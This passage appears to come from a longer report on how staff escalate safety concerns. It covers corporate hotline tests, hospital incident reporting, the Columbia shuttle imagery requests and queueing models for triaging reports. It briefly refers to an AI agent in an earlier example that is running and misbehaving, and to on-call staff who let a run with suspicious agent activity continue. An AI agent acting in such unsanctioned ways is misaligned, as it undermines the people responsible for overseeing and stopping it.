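An experiment could separate these reasons better than any questionnaire. A large employer could promise half its offices a reply within two days and the other half a reply within thirty, keep those promises, change nothing else about the hotline, and count the reports. If delay deters people, the first group should report more, especially about urgent problems. The surveys described here can't replace such a trial because they ask people to explain choices they have already made. Davis and colleagues varied what people knew about the wait in their experiments, but they studied customers, who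 don't have to worry about a boss's reaction.

### What happened when a researcher used the hotlines

Whatever role these expectations play, it is worth knowing whether they are accurate. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested corporate hotlines by sending them reports. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, drew 250 firms at random from 685 large and mid-sized companies listed in the United States. He then wrote to them in 2017 with four concerns, each phrased as a request for guidance so that the firm would have to reply if it took the matter seriously:

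- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and he may later vote on the company's zoning.
- Someone has been holding back invoices.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to the staff who drink with the client, which leaves out an employee who abstains for religious reasons.

Experienced compliance officers had helped him choose the scenarios and make them as untidy as real reports. He submitted them only through web forms and e-mail, because phone operators recorded the same report very differently. (One firm's line cut him off twice, after 11 minutes and again after 13, just as the operator was looking for a PIN.) He sent the messages in random order over two months and checked after about two weeks for any reply other than an automatic acknowledgement.

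He first had to reach the hotlines. When he rang the phone lines and followed the web links in the firms' codes of conduct, he found 53 obstacles of twelve kinds.

| Medium | Obstacle | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Link led only to the hotline provider's general page | 20 |
| Web | Site incomplete or not working | 13 |
| Web | Website error | 6 |
| Web | Access problems that came and went | 2 |
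| Web | Link led to the wrong page | 1 |
| Web | Conflicting links | 1 |
| E-mail | Message bounced | 4 |
| E-mail | Sender had to use a company account | 1 |
| Phone | Line disconnected | 2 |
| Phone | Wrong number | 1 |
| Phone | Person answering didn't know it was the hotline | 1 |
| Phone | Access problems that came and went | 1 |

Soltes found at least one obstacle at 49 firms, which is 20% of the sample, or 21% of the 231 firms whose hotlines he could test. Some obstacles only caused delay. For example, the provider would tell anyone who followed a general link to get the right address from their own company. Others, such as disconnected phones, made the route useless. A few undermined the promise of anonymity. One employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, but later used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

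Soltes acknowledges that employees may have better contact details on an internal site, so the 20% figure could be too high for them. He thinks it is more likely to be too low, because some faults are visible only from inside the company. His sample probably also makes hotlines look better than they generally are. The average firm in it was worth $32 billion, about five times the average for all listed companies, and small firms are less likely to have a compliance department.

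Once a message got through, firms mostly replied. Of 638 inquiries, 64 (10%) were closed without an answer or still unanswered after two weeks. The average time to a first reply was 4.7 days, ranging from 4.1 days for the invoices to 5.3 for the employee who didn't drink. The averages are a little uncertain, because Soltes lists response times for 628 inquiries but counts only 574 as answered. The journal version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), also puts the share of firms that fail to respond in a timely way at about 10%. Soltes concludes that the common charge that companies ignore their hotlines is overstated.

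Employees at large American companies who expect to wait a month for any reply are therefore probably too pessimistic. But a first reply is often only a request for more information. Soltes could not continue the exchange without wasting the firms' time and adding to his legal risk, so his data don't show how long a useful answer would have taken.

For an urgent problem, even these times are borderline. In the earlier example, where the harm was 5 days away on average, the engineer would have preferred the formal channel only if its delay was below about 4.4 days. The average first reply in Soltes's test took slightly longer than that. One firm took three weeks to answer the question about the car park, apologised about its mailbox, and told him that this was definitely a conflict of interest. Soltes remarks that such a late answer is little help to someone who has to decide what to do.

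Speed does not guarantee quality either. When asked about lending the car park, 46 firms gave a definite answer without asking for further details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One saw no reason to object because lending it was another way to be a good steward to the community, while another replied that its anti-bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited the arrangement. Firms with signs of weak financial controls were somewhat more likely to say yes, but the sample is too small to put much weight on this. Two firms treated the withheld invoices, a possible accounting fraud, as a matter for human resources.

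A hotline can also take calls that nobody properly investigates, and employees who then decide that reporting is pointless are right. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a home-security company whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager wrote that before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. ADT later found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft scheme. The company lost over $100,000, but a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

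Futility seems to be the exception, though. In another of ECI's *Stat of the Week* (2022) releases, 67% of employees who had reported misconduct in the past year were satisfied with their organisation's response. People who expect nothing to happen are less likely to report, so those who did report may have chosen the more promising cases. Even so, the satisfaction rate is much higher than the reasons people give for staying silent would suggest.

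One explanation for the difference is that even the person who made a report often doesn't know it succeeded. Several firms told Soltes that they would not share the outcome of an investigation, and he notes that people who report usually don't learn what happened even when the company dismisses someone. Those who do find out probably hear it second-hand.

### How long cases take, and who handles them

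NAVEX, the reporting-software vendor cited earlier, has the longest run of figures on how long cases take to close. Its median rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, but that is still below the medians of 32 days in 2011, 39 in 2014 and 46 in 2015 given in Security Magazine's *Report Says Companies Leave Whistleblowers Waiting, Aren't Hearing About Retaliation* (2016). NAVEX then regarded an average of 30 days as best practice. The comparison is rough because NAVEX's customers have changed since, but an employee who formed her impression of hotlines in 2015 may well expect a longer wait than she would have today.

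A second vendor, Ethico, reports faster times. *The 2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report* (Ethico, 2026) gives an average of 24 days to close a case in 2025, about two days more than the year before, with 81% of cases closed within 30 days. A few very long cases usually pull an average above the median, so Ethico's median is probably below 24 days. The two vendors have different customers, and both sell products meant to speed up investigations.

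The change in NAVEX's figures is worse for urgent reports than the median suggests. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) reports a fall in the share of cases open for more than 100 days, but also a significant fall in the share closed within 10 days. An engineer with a running agent needs her case closed quickly, and it makes little difference to her whether a slow one takes 90 days or 120.

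NAVEX calls this a sign of "pressure on the system". It lists workforce reductions and more complex cases among the possible causes, but says it can't identify the real one from its data. Ethico also blames complexity, and mentions more reports about conflicts of interest, privacy and information security. Both companies are describing their own customers' performance, so neither has an obvious interest in concluding that those customers hired too few investigators.

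The volume of reports has grown. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary of NAVEX's findings for corporate lawyers, gives a record median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 0.9 in 2010 and nearly 5% above the previous two years.

Under Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of open cases equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. A company with 10,000 employees and NAVEX's median reporting rate would have received about 157 reports in 2024 and 165 in 2025. If each report stayed open for 21 days in 2024 and 28 days in 2025, the average number of open cases facing investigators would have risen from about 9 to about 13. That is an increase of about 40%, while the number of reports rose by only 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because Little's law uses averages and NAVEX publishes medians. The true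 numbers of open cases are probably larger.

There is little direct evidence on how handlers behave under such a load, but an experiment shows that they don't give every report the same attention. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes how researchers gave 83 highly experienced corporate audit committee members an allegation of financial wrongdoing by executives, then had them judge its credibility and decide how much to spend investigating it. The researchers found that committee members can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. The study was about anonymity, so it doesn't show what effect a shortage of time would have. But if people who control the budget underfund investigations of anonymous reports, an overworked investigator might well leave those reports until last. An employee who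 hides her name out of fear could then face the other two problems as well, a longer wait and a weaker investigation.

### Telling the boss because he is the boss

Hotlines may receive so few first reports simply because employees who spot a mistake tell their manager as a normal part of their work and never think of the hotline. Vandekerckhove argues in Board Agenda that people who raise a concern with their line manager think they are doing their job and don't yet see themselves as whistleblowers. They begin to suspect something worse only when the manager shows no interest, or when the chief executive promises to look into it and nothing changes.

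On this account, a faster hotline would hardly affect first reports, because staff had not compared the two routes. Several facts fit this. In the ECI figures from 2021, 70% of people who reported misconduct did so within a week, which suggests that many mentioned it in the ordinary course of work. OpenAI's policy, like many others, steers most safety concerns towards normal discussion. In the 2011 survey, 63% of respondents said being able to report anonymously was a good thing, yet most people who reported misconduct went to their supervisors, who knew who they were.

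The order in which people try different routes also counts against delay as the main explanation. In the British cases, designated channels such as hotlines and compliance contacts received 4% of first reports, 10% of second reports and 14% of third reports. If slowness had put people off these channels at the start, it should have put them off more once they had already lost weeks. The simpler reading is that people turn to the hotline when their managers have failed them, although the urgent problems may have dropped out by then, leaving only the long-running ones.

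Differences in who uses these channels support the same conclusion. Managers and executives turned to them earlier than administrative, skilled or unskilled workers did, and Vandekerckhove says that blue-collar workers don't seem to think of the channels at all. The wait is presumably the same for everyone, so differences in familiarity, or in how comfortable people feel dealing with a compliance officer, explain this better than differences in the expected wait.

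The advice-line cases are biased, because people whose managers fixed the problem straight away had no reason to call. That makes managers look less responsive than they are, and it probably understates how many first reports go to them. Vandekerckhove concludes that whistleblowers should go to the regulator first, but this bias makes that hard to accept as general advice. It may be good advice for someone who already has grounds to think her managers are involved.

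The simple explanation is probably right about most first reports, but it is much less convincing about later ones. An employee whose manager has brushed her off knows that she has a problem and has to choose deliberately between the hotline, a more senior manager and an outsider. In the British cases, 33% of second reports went to higher management, more than three times as many as went to designated channels. Of third reports, 35% went outside the organisation. Yet according to the people who used them, designated channels triggered more investigations and were more effective at stopping the wrongdoing than managers were. In at least half of those cases, the whistleblower still didn't trust that the investigation was serious.

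Delay and fear both matter more when a staff member has already told her manager and is deciding whether to report formally than when she first chose whom to tell. A confidential channel can no longer hide her identity from the manager, so it protects her less. If he has done nothing for a week, a ten-day investigation that starts now will end 17 days after she told him.

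## What do staff do instead, and what is lost?

Hospital staff who notice a mistake can tell a colleague instead of filing an incident report. For example, a nurse who finds that a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose can tell him and watch him correct it. The patient is then safe, but unless she also files a report, nobody else in the hospital learns that the mistake happened.

### A form or a quiet word

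Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia between 2001 and 2003. Just over 70% of the staff they approached replied. The questionnaire listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting an incident and asked staff how far they agreed with each. Eight of those reasons follow.

| Reason for not reporting | Doctors who agreed | Nurses who agreed |
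|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback on what was done | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| The form takes too long and I don't have time | 54.2% | 44.1% |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| I forget when the ward is busy | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| There is no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| Reporting is unlikely to change the system | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Talking to the person involved is enough | 24.9% | 11.5% |
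| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3% | 18.1% |

Lack of feedback was the most common complaint in both professions, but complaining about it isn't the same as thinking that reporting is futile. About twice as many people said they never heard back as said that reporting was unlikely to change anything, so at least 30% or so of the nurses must have agreed with the first statement and not the second. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a small survey of surgeons and trainees, found the same split, with about two-thirds thinking feedback was poor but 28 of the 39 believing that somebody acted on reports.

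The doctors who said the form took too long meant the time they spent filling it in, which is part of the burden of reporting (c in the earlier model), not the delay before a response (d). They would therefore be helped by a shorter form rather than a faster investigation. Like the misconduct surveys, the questionnaire did not ask about delay.

A quarter of the doctors thought that talking to the person involved settled the matter. Some of them may have known little about how to file a report instead. Only 43% of doctors knew how to get an incident form, compared with 88% of nurses, and more than 40% of the senior doctors had never completed one.

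Whether staff reported an incident also depended on its type. Staff said they reported patients' falls most often and pressure sores least often. A fall happens at a particular moment and somebody often sees it, whereas a sore develops gradually and may have no single cause. Only 42% of staff thought they should always report a drug error that someone caught before it reached the patient.

Later research supports Evans and colleagues on feedback but not on fear. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review (a survey of existing research on a topic), includes a study of 251 Iranian nurses who cited both lack of feedback and fear of blame, demotion and financial penalties. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* covers 308 nurses at 15 Jordanian hospitals, where the main barriers were worry about discipline,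 fear of blame, and forgetting to report. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* used survey statements very similar to the Australian ones. About 60% of the cancer staff surveyed were worried about legal action or getting into trouble, and 34% said they never got feedback.

Staff in South Africa and Indonesia also complain of hearing nothing back. A junior doctor quoted in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* said there was little motivation to fill in the forms because "we don't even know what happens to them". *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* links the small number of reports from Indonesian nurses to the same problem.

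Most likely, poor feedback is common nearly everywhere, while fear varies with the law and the employer. The Australian reporting system gave reporters statutory immunity, which may be why so few of its users worried about discipline. But Evans and colleagues suspect that some people gave socially acceptable answers, even though the questionnaire was anonymous.

### Fixing the problem and moving on

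Nurses often tell nobody. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed nurses at work rather than asking them what they did. In 239 hours with 26 nurses at nine hospitals, they saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for an unnecessary procedure. The other 166 were what they called problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing, late or wrong, or that something got in her way.

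For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and whoever supplied the linen didn't know there was a problem.

Nurses did something that might lead to the removal of the cause in only 7% of cases, or about 12 problems. Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem, even a phone call or a remark to a manager, so no more than 7% can have ended in a formal report unless nurses filed some after the observers had left. Most of the remaining 93% were workarounds rather than bypass.

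When nurses needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the fault. They did this for 42% of the problems and did the opposite for only 7%. Asking a friend protected a nurse's reputation for coping and helped her avoid an argument with a bad-tempered doctor.

Nine of the ten nurses the researchers observed for a whole shift stayed an average of 45 unpaid minutes afterwards to finish looking after their patients, so laziness doesn't explain any of this. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Hospitals train nurses to solve problems personally, staff wards so efficiently that nobody has spare time, and give nurses so much independence that managers are seldom around to help.

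The habit also sustains itself. A patch removes the obstacle and, with it, the pressure to fix the cause. The cause then produces another obstacle, and patching that one takes time the nurse might have spent fixing the cause. Most of the nurses who discussed it in interviews found it gratifying to get round an obstacle on their own, and 70% believed their manager expected them to. Others had given up suggesting changes. One said that nurses on her floor used to do so, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

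The researchers chose all but the first of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so the sample was not representative and ordinary hospitals may well do worse. About a third of the observation took place at that first hospital, although its nurses responded to problems in much the same way as those at the other eight.

### The Columbia imagery requests

In January 2003, NASA engineers raised a concern about the space shuttle Columbia several times, but their managers failed to act on it. The shuttle took off on 16 January, and about 80 seconds later a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three separate attempts to get the US military to photograph the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation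 Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the three attempts from e-mails, logs and interviews.

During a mission, a request of this kind was supposed to go to the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support, then to the Mission Management Team, and finally to the Flight Dynamics Officer, who would contact the military. None of the three requests started on this route.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
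|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed launch photographs | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, in person | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, by phone | Austin called the military's shuttle support office |
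| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a shuttle engineering manager, by e-mail | Shack told him on 22 January that the managers responsible for the orbiter were not seeking images |

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of the same report, Page's group first saw the strike on the morning after launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus. Page went to Hale, who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for military images. Hale agreed to look into it. Two days later, Rocha e-mailed an engineering manager to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

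The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors who were assessing how bad the damage might be, held its first formal meeting on 21 January. Everyone there wanted photographs. They asked Rocha to pursue the request through his own division, largely because managers from the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team had taken little part in their work. That afternoon he wrote to Shack that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

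The engineers left the usual channel less because it was slow than because they felt more comfortable with their own superiors. Some later told investigators that they would have risked ridicule by pressing their safety concerns. Because their request came through the engineering division, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

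On the morning of 22 January, Hale called a military representative at Kennedy without first asking Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. The representative was not the designated contact for such requests, but contacted US Strategic Command within an hour, and an officer there started to identify suitable telescopes and other equipment. Hale also tried to make the request official by asking Phil Engelauf, a mission operations manager, to have the Flight Dynamics Officer submit it.

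Austin then phoned Ham to tell her what he and Hale had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believes that she asked him who wanted the pictures, and that he told her about White's call. She then asked Engelauf and three other managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and all of them said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the one group whose job was to analyse the strike. At 8.30 a.m., NASA's liaison officer called Strategic Command to cancel the request, explaining that NASA had found its own resources. The request had lasted less than 90 minutes.

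About an hour after the cancellation, Ham e-mailed Austin and a colleague to ask whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger the shuttle, and Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO".

The word "requirement" also hindered the request for images. A contractor's manager told Pam Madera, who led the Debris Assessment Team with Rocha, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but could not name a rule that made the images compulsory. They also needed the images to prove that the damage was dangerous enough to justify taking them.

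The team also mistook the refusal for a final answer to Rocha's e-mail, when Ham had stopped the action that Hale and Austin started. Rocha drafted a message calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it, showed it to a colleague and never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command. When Barbara Conte of mission operations offered the next day to pursue the request through her own department, he turned her down because he thought the managers would still have to agree. She raised it anyway with a flight director, who checked with Engelauf and told colleagues that he considered it "a dead issue".

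The evidence that the official channel would have saved the crew is weak. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met five times in 16 days. It met on the morning of 21 January and not again until the 24th. NASA later worked out that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the astronauts if managers had established before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic. A request that waited for the next meeting would have missed that date. Ham could have acted between meetings, as she did when she cancelled the unofficial request, but she had already said on the 21st that there was not much anyone could do about the foam. She might well have refused an official request too, but she would have had to refuse the engineers who made it, and they could have asked why and appealed to someone above her.

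The informal route was also slower than it looks from the 90 minutes alone. Page spoke to Hale on 17 January, but Hale did not call the military until the 22nd, after a holiday weekend. By then, it was already too late to establish the damage in time to attempt a rescue. Hale had no obligation to call sooner, or to tell Page that he hadn't called.

### What the organisation loses

Ham cancelled the request because nobody appeared to own it. An entry in an official queue would have named a person for her to call. Instead, she asked people who were likely to know, and when none of them claimed the request, she treated it as a mistake. The informal requests had left some record, since Rocha's was in writing, but not where Ham would see it when making her decision.

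The managers also missed the pattern of requests. Page's photo analysts had asked for pictures, and engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had asked through both their contractor and NASA's engineering division. In a single log, Ham would have seen repeated requests for the same thing over five days. Instead, the information that reached her looked more like two colleagues had gone outside the rules.

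Patterns are even harder to see on a hospital ward, where each failure is small. Suppose a fault disrupts nurses' work 20 times in a month, and each time there is a 7% chance that the nurse tells a manager who could remove the cause. If the nurses decide independently, that manager has about a 41% chance of hearing about the fault at least twice. If the reports are split evenly between two managers, each manager's chance falls to about 15%. A manager who has heard about the fault only once can reasonably assume it was a one-off. Patterns are probably hardest to see in gradual harms such as pressure sores, because a single case seldom looks like an incident.

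Senior managers may then believe that nothing is wrong. Cleary and Doyle cite a survey of more than 2,000 managers and clinicians in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in which 90% of executive directors thought the service would handle staff concerns appropriately, but only 26% of nurses agreed. In the 2014 survey of NHS staff, 93% knew how to report a concern, but only 57% were confident that anyone would address it, so not knowing how to report can't explain much of the nurses' doubt.

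An informal warning also depends on whom people happen to know. Page's contact, Hale, understood military imaging. Austin did not know the procedure, and Conte seems to have thought that the shuttle would have to pass over Hawaii, which was only one of many suitable sites. Managers also rely on people they know. Ham and her colleagues took advice from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close connections to shuttle management, who assured them that any damage would only need repair after landing. Schomburg was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles but had no special knowledge of the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam may have hit. Nobody checked the limits of his expertise. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers got much of their information informally, and that this kept relevant analysis from reaching them, even as they worried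 whether their staff were following proper channels.

Finally, a warning tends to weaken as people pass it on. Rocha's team thought they could not do their job properly without photographs, but Austin told Hale that "some analysts" were interested in getting some.

The official channel had the same fault. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team presented its findings to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. It had found no threat to the flight, but stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that the debris was far larger than anything in its computer model's test data. An hour later, the manager summarised the findings for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He did mention "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about whether the damage would mean anything more than repairs. The log entry then recorded that there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue.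 The official minutes, which Ham signed, left out the foam strike.

A formal route preserves a warning only if the original report is passed on with the summary and the reporter can check how people understood it. Rocha noticed that Ham had been given the impression that the analysis was finished, and he wrote to the manager to correct it. The manager told Ham at the next meeting, three days later. By then, the remaining analysis had also found no threat.

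### What the informal route gains

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Officers at Strategic Command were working on the problem within an hour of Hale's phone call, and the nurse who borrowed linen had it in minutes. No form is fast enough to protect a patient who is about to get the wrong drug, so any sensible reporting system has to allow for staff speaking up first and writing it down later.

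Informal reports also take little time. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study met about six or seven failures in an eight-hour shift and lost 33 minutes to them, or roughly five minutes each. If a written report took 10 minutes, reporting every failure would take more than an hour of each shift, about twice as long as the failures themselves. Ten such reports would take 100 minutes. Nurses as a group would recover that time if just one report removed a fault that would otherwise have delayed them by five minutes on 20 more occasions, but most of the time saved would go to nurses other than the one who wrote the reports.

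Some problems would never reach a form. More than half of the staff in the Australian survey did not think a drug error caught in time always deserved a report, so many of these errors are either mentioned to a colleague or not mentioned at all. Managers who walk around and listen can pick up such remarks. Tucker and Edmondson found managers were more likely to learn of problems on a unit when they were physically present. In research that Cleary and Doyle describe, NHS leaders who went looking for weaknesses used formal incident reports together with "softer intelligence", including unannounced visits and conversations with staff and patients. Other leaders relied on a few sources that reassured them. Conversation gives leaders context that a form may leave out, such as that a ward has had the same fault for months and everyone is tired of it.

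Staff working informally can answer questions that nobody in charge has asked. In the last week of Columbia's flight, two engineers wondered whether the shuttle could land safely if heat had burst two of its tyres. They at first ruled out using a NASA simulator because the Mission Management Team had not formally requested the work, then arranged to run the tests after hours. The simulated landings were survivable, though the malfunction was very serious. One of the engineers sent his favourable results widely, but sent his worst ones only to his managers and a few selected colleagues. None of the two engineers' concerns reached the Mission Management Team.

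An informal report can also remove the cause of a problem if it goes to the right person. In one of the hospitals, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him in his specialised bed, which her own unit needed back. A nurse on the cancer ward returned the bed and also phoned the manager of the intensive-care unit. She said she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, and explained what had happened so that the manager could talk to the nurse who had left the bed. The researchers don't mention her filing a form, but the manager could make sure that the whole unit knew the rule. The call worked because the mistake had one source and the cancer-ward nurse knew whom to call. If nurses from several units had been making the same mistake, she would have had to call each unit's manager.

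## How does triage work when reports arrive by two routes?

Triage means deciding which reports to handle first and which not to pursue when they arrive faster than staff can investigate them. OpenAI's on-call staff were doing this on 27 June 2026 when they advised that a run with suspicious agent activity did not need to stop. Triage staff can rank only the reports they receive, and reporters may have taken the most urgent problems elsewhere.

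Hospitals usually sort safety reports by how much harm the patient suffered. Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, spoke to 110 people, most of them Australian health staff who review incidents. The nurse or doctor who reports an incident gives it a score, for example from 1 for an unexpected death to 4 for a near miss or no harm. Someone else, sometimes a line manager with a conflict of interest, then checks the score. An executive director typically looks first at incidents that score 1 or 2, and a committee confirms the score and chooses how to investigate. This can take a while because executives are busy. A local manager or review team may look quickly at the less serious incidents, and some get no meaningful review.

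A harm score is a poor measure of urgency. The misbehaving agent in the earlier example is still running but has hurt nobody yet, so it would score 4, the same as a near miss that could never happen again. If triage staff sorted reports strictly by harm, they would leave the agent until last. Hospital staff should deal with any immediate danger before anyone decides the score, and reviewers sometimes consider how bad a near miss could have been.

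### Reports the desk never receives

Problems that staff fix on the spot often never reach the people who triage reports. A nurse quoted in *Fix and forget or fix and report* doesn't file a report when she phones a doctor to clarify an order, so triage staff at her hospital can't tell how often such calls happen.

Some organisations also fail to record concerns that staff raise with someone in authority. *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016), a study for the accountancy body ACCA, draws on interviews with 26 people who ran reporting channels at a British hospital trust, a bank, an engineering company and a South-East Asian government. The trust did not record concerns that staff raised with local managers, and the bank did not necessarily log a letter to its chief executive. The engineering company required local compliance and personnel managers to record any concern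 that might involve a breach of the rules, and its central team searched the combined records for patterns. So an organisation can learn about some informal reports without requiring everyone to use a hotline.

People may also file a report, give up on it and get help elsewhere. *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) describes ticket queues, in which a manager learns that a customer has left only when the customer's turn comes. A safety handler's backlog may likewise contain reports of problems that a colleague fixed weeks ago, and she can't tell which ones until she opens them.

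### One handler and four reports a week

The following queue is an illustration with invented numbers. Reports arrive at random, 4 a week on average. A single handler can close 5 a week on average, though some take her much longer than others. In the standard queueing model for this situation, the average time from filing to closure, in days, is

T = 7 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reports she can close in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With μ at 5 and λ at 4, a report takes 7 days on average. She works on it for 1.4 of those days, and it waits for the other 5.6 because reports sometimes arrive in clusters and a difficult one delays the ones behind it.

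If reporters can mark some reports as urgent, and the handler sets aside non-urgent reports whenever an urgent one arrives, then only other urgent reports can delay an urgent report. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) analyses a rule of this kind, under which low-priority customers are served only when no high-priority customer is present. If reporters mark a share p of reports as urgent, those take 7/(5 − 4p) days on average.

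The handler works at the same speed whether or not she prioritizes urgent reports. As long as she loses no time switching between cases, the average time across all reports stays at 7 days, so any days saved on urgent reports are added to the others.

| Share marked urgent | Average time for urgent reports | Average time for other reports | Days saved by the urgent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 days | – |
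| 20% | 1.7 days | 8.3 days | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 days | 11.7 days | 9.3 |
| 90% | 5 days | 25 days | 20 |
| All | 7 days | – | – |

Suppose a fifth of the reports are urgent. If reporters mark only those, the urgent reports take 1.7 days and the others wait a little over a day longer than they would without triage, which is a worthwhile trade-off. If reporters mark 90% of all reports as urgent, the truly urgent ones take 5 days, and if they mark all of them, triage makes no difference to the wait.

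The temptation to overstate urgency also grows as more people do it. When 20% of reports are marked urgent, the label shortens a reporter's wait by 6.7 days. When 90% are marked urgent, someone who honestly reports a minor problem waits 25 days, and could shorten that wait by 20 days by marking the report urgent.

Staff can jump the same queue without using the label. Suppose people with urgent problems phone the handler directly, and she drops her other work to help them. Urgent cases still take 1.7 days and the rest 8.3, but the log now contains only the slow ones, 3.2 a week. A manager who thought these were her whole workload would expect them to take 3.9 days on average. He might conclude that she was working at half speed, although she was as busy as before.

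### Do reporters overstate urgency?

Staff do overstate the severity of incidents they report, although hospital records suggest that they understate it too. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* covers 3,142 surgical incidents that staff reported at Ninewells Hospital in Scotland between 2004 and 2009. Staff marked 81 as "red", the most serious category, but 19 of these (23%) did not meet the criteria. The reviewers suggest that reporters were biased or did not know the criteria.

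That is a direct measurement of overstatement, but the effect on triage would be tiny, too small to notice in the example queue. Red reports made up less than 3% of the total, and would have made up about 2% if everyone had followed the criteria. Participants in Bierbaum and colleagues' study also said that reporters often choose too high a score and that committees commonly lower it. The participants blamed misunderstanding of the criteria, and there is little evidence here that staff exaggerate deliberately to get a faster answer.

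In a much larger study, *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how useful reporters' ratings are for triage, using 101,239 reports from a Canadian hospital system. Specialists there had passed 2,675 of the reports to an expert committee, which judged 1,037 to be severe. The researchers set aside a fifth of all the reports and compared ways of sorting them. When they sorted by reporters' ratings, most serious first, the top 200 reports contained 21% of that set's severe cases, compared with 77% when they used a language model trained on the committee's judgements.

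This comparison is somewhat unfair to the reporters. Chen and colleagues counted every report that never reached the committee as not severe, so a nurse who correctly spotted a serious case that the specialists then missed would count as wrong. When the researchers repeated the test using only reports that the committee had judged, the figures were 41% for the reporters and 83% for the model. The reporters' 41% is only slightly better than chance, because shuffling the roughly 535 reports in this smaller test would have put about 37% of the severe cases in the first 200.

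Reporters' ratings are useful for a rough first sort of the full set, where a random shuffle would have put only about 1% of the severe cases in the first 200. But they are almost useless for ranking the reports that specialists have already picked out as possibly severe. A triage desk that relied on the ratings alone would spend much of its time on the wrong cases, even if every reporter was honest.

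### Too many reports, or too few investigators?

Triage becomes harder as the number of reports grows. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae argued that health services had copied the aviation industry's reporting systems without the investigation and follow-up that make them useful. Health services asked staff to report almost anything that did or could cause harm, and treated a rising number of reports as a success. Patients' falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the NHS's national system. Macrae noted that airline investigators worry that too many reports will hide the important ones. He suggested that hospitals might count common falls another way and keep incident reports for serious, unusual or unexpected events.

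Later writers have mostly agreed about the overload but proposed different remedies. In a reply titled *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a group that had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports agreed that more reports should not be the goal but saw a case for targeted reporting. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016), another article in the same journal described local and national systems as overwhelmed and recommended that they concentrate on learning within each healthcare provider. *System-wide analysis of qualitative hospital incident data* describes manual review as "swamped" and tests software that summarises reports in bulk, though experts still have to refine the results.

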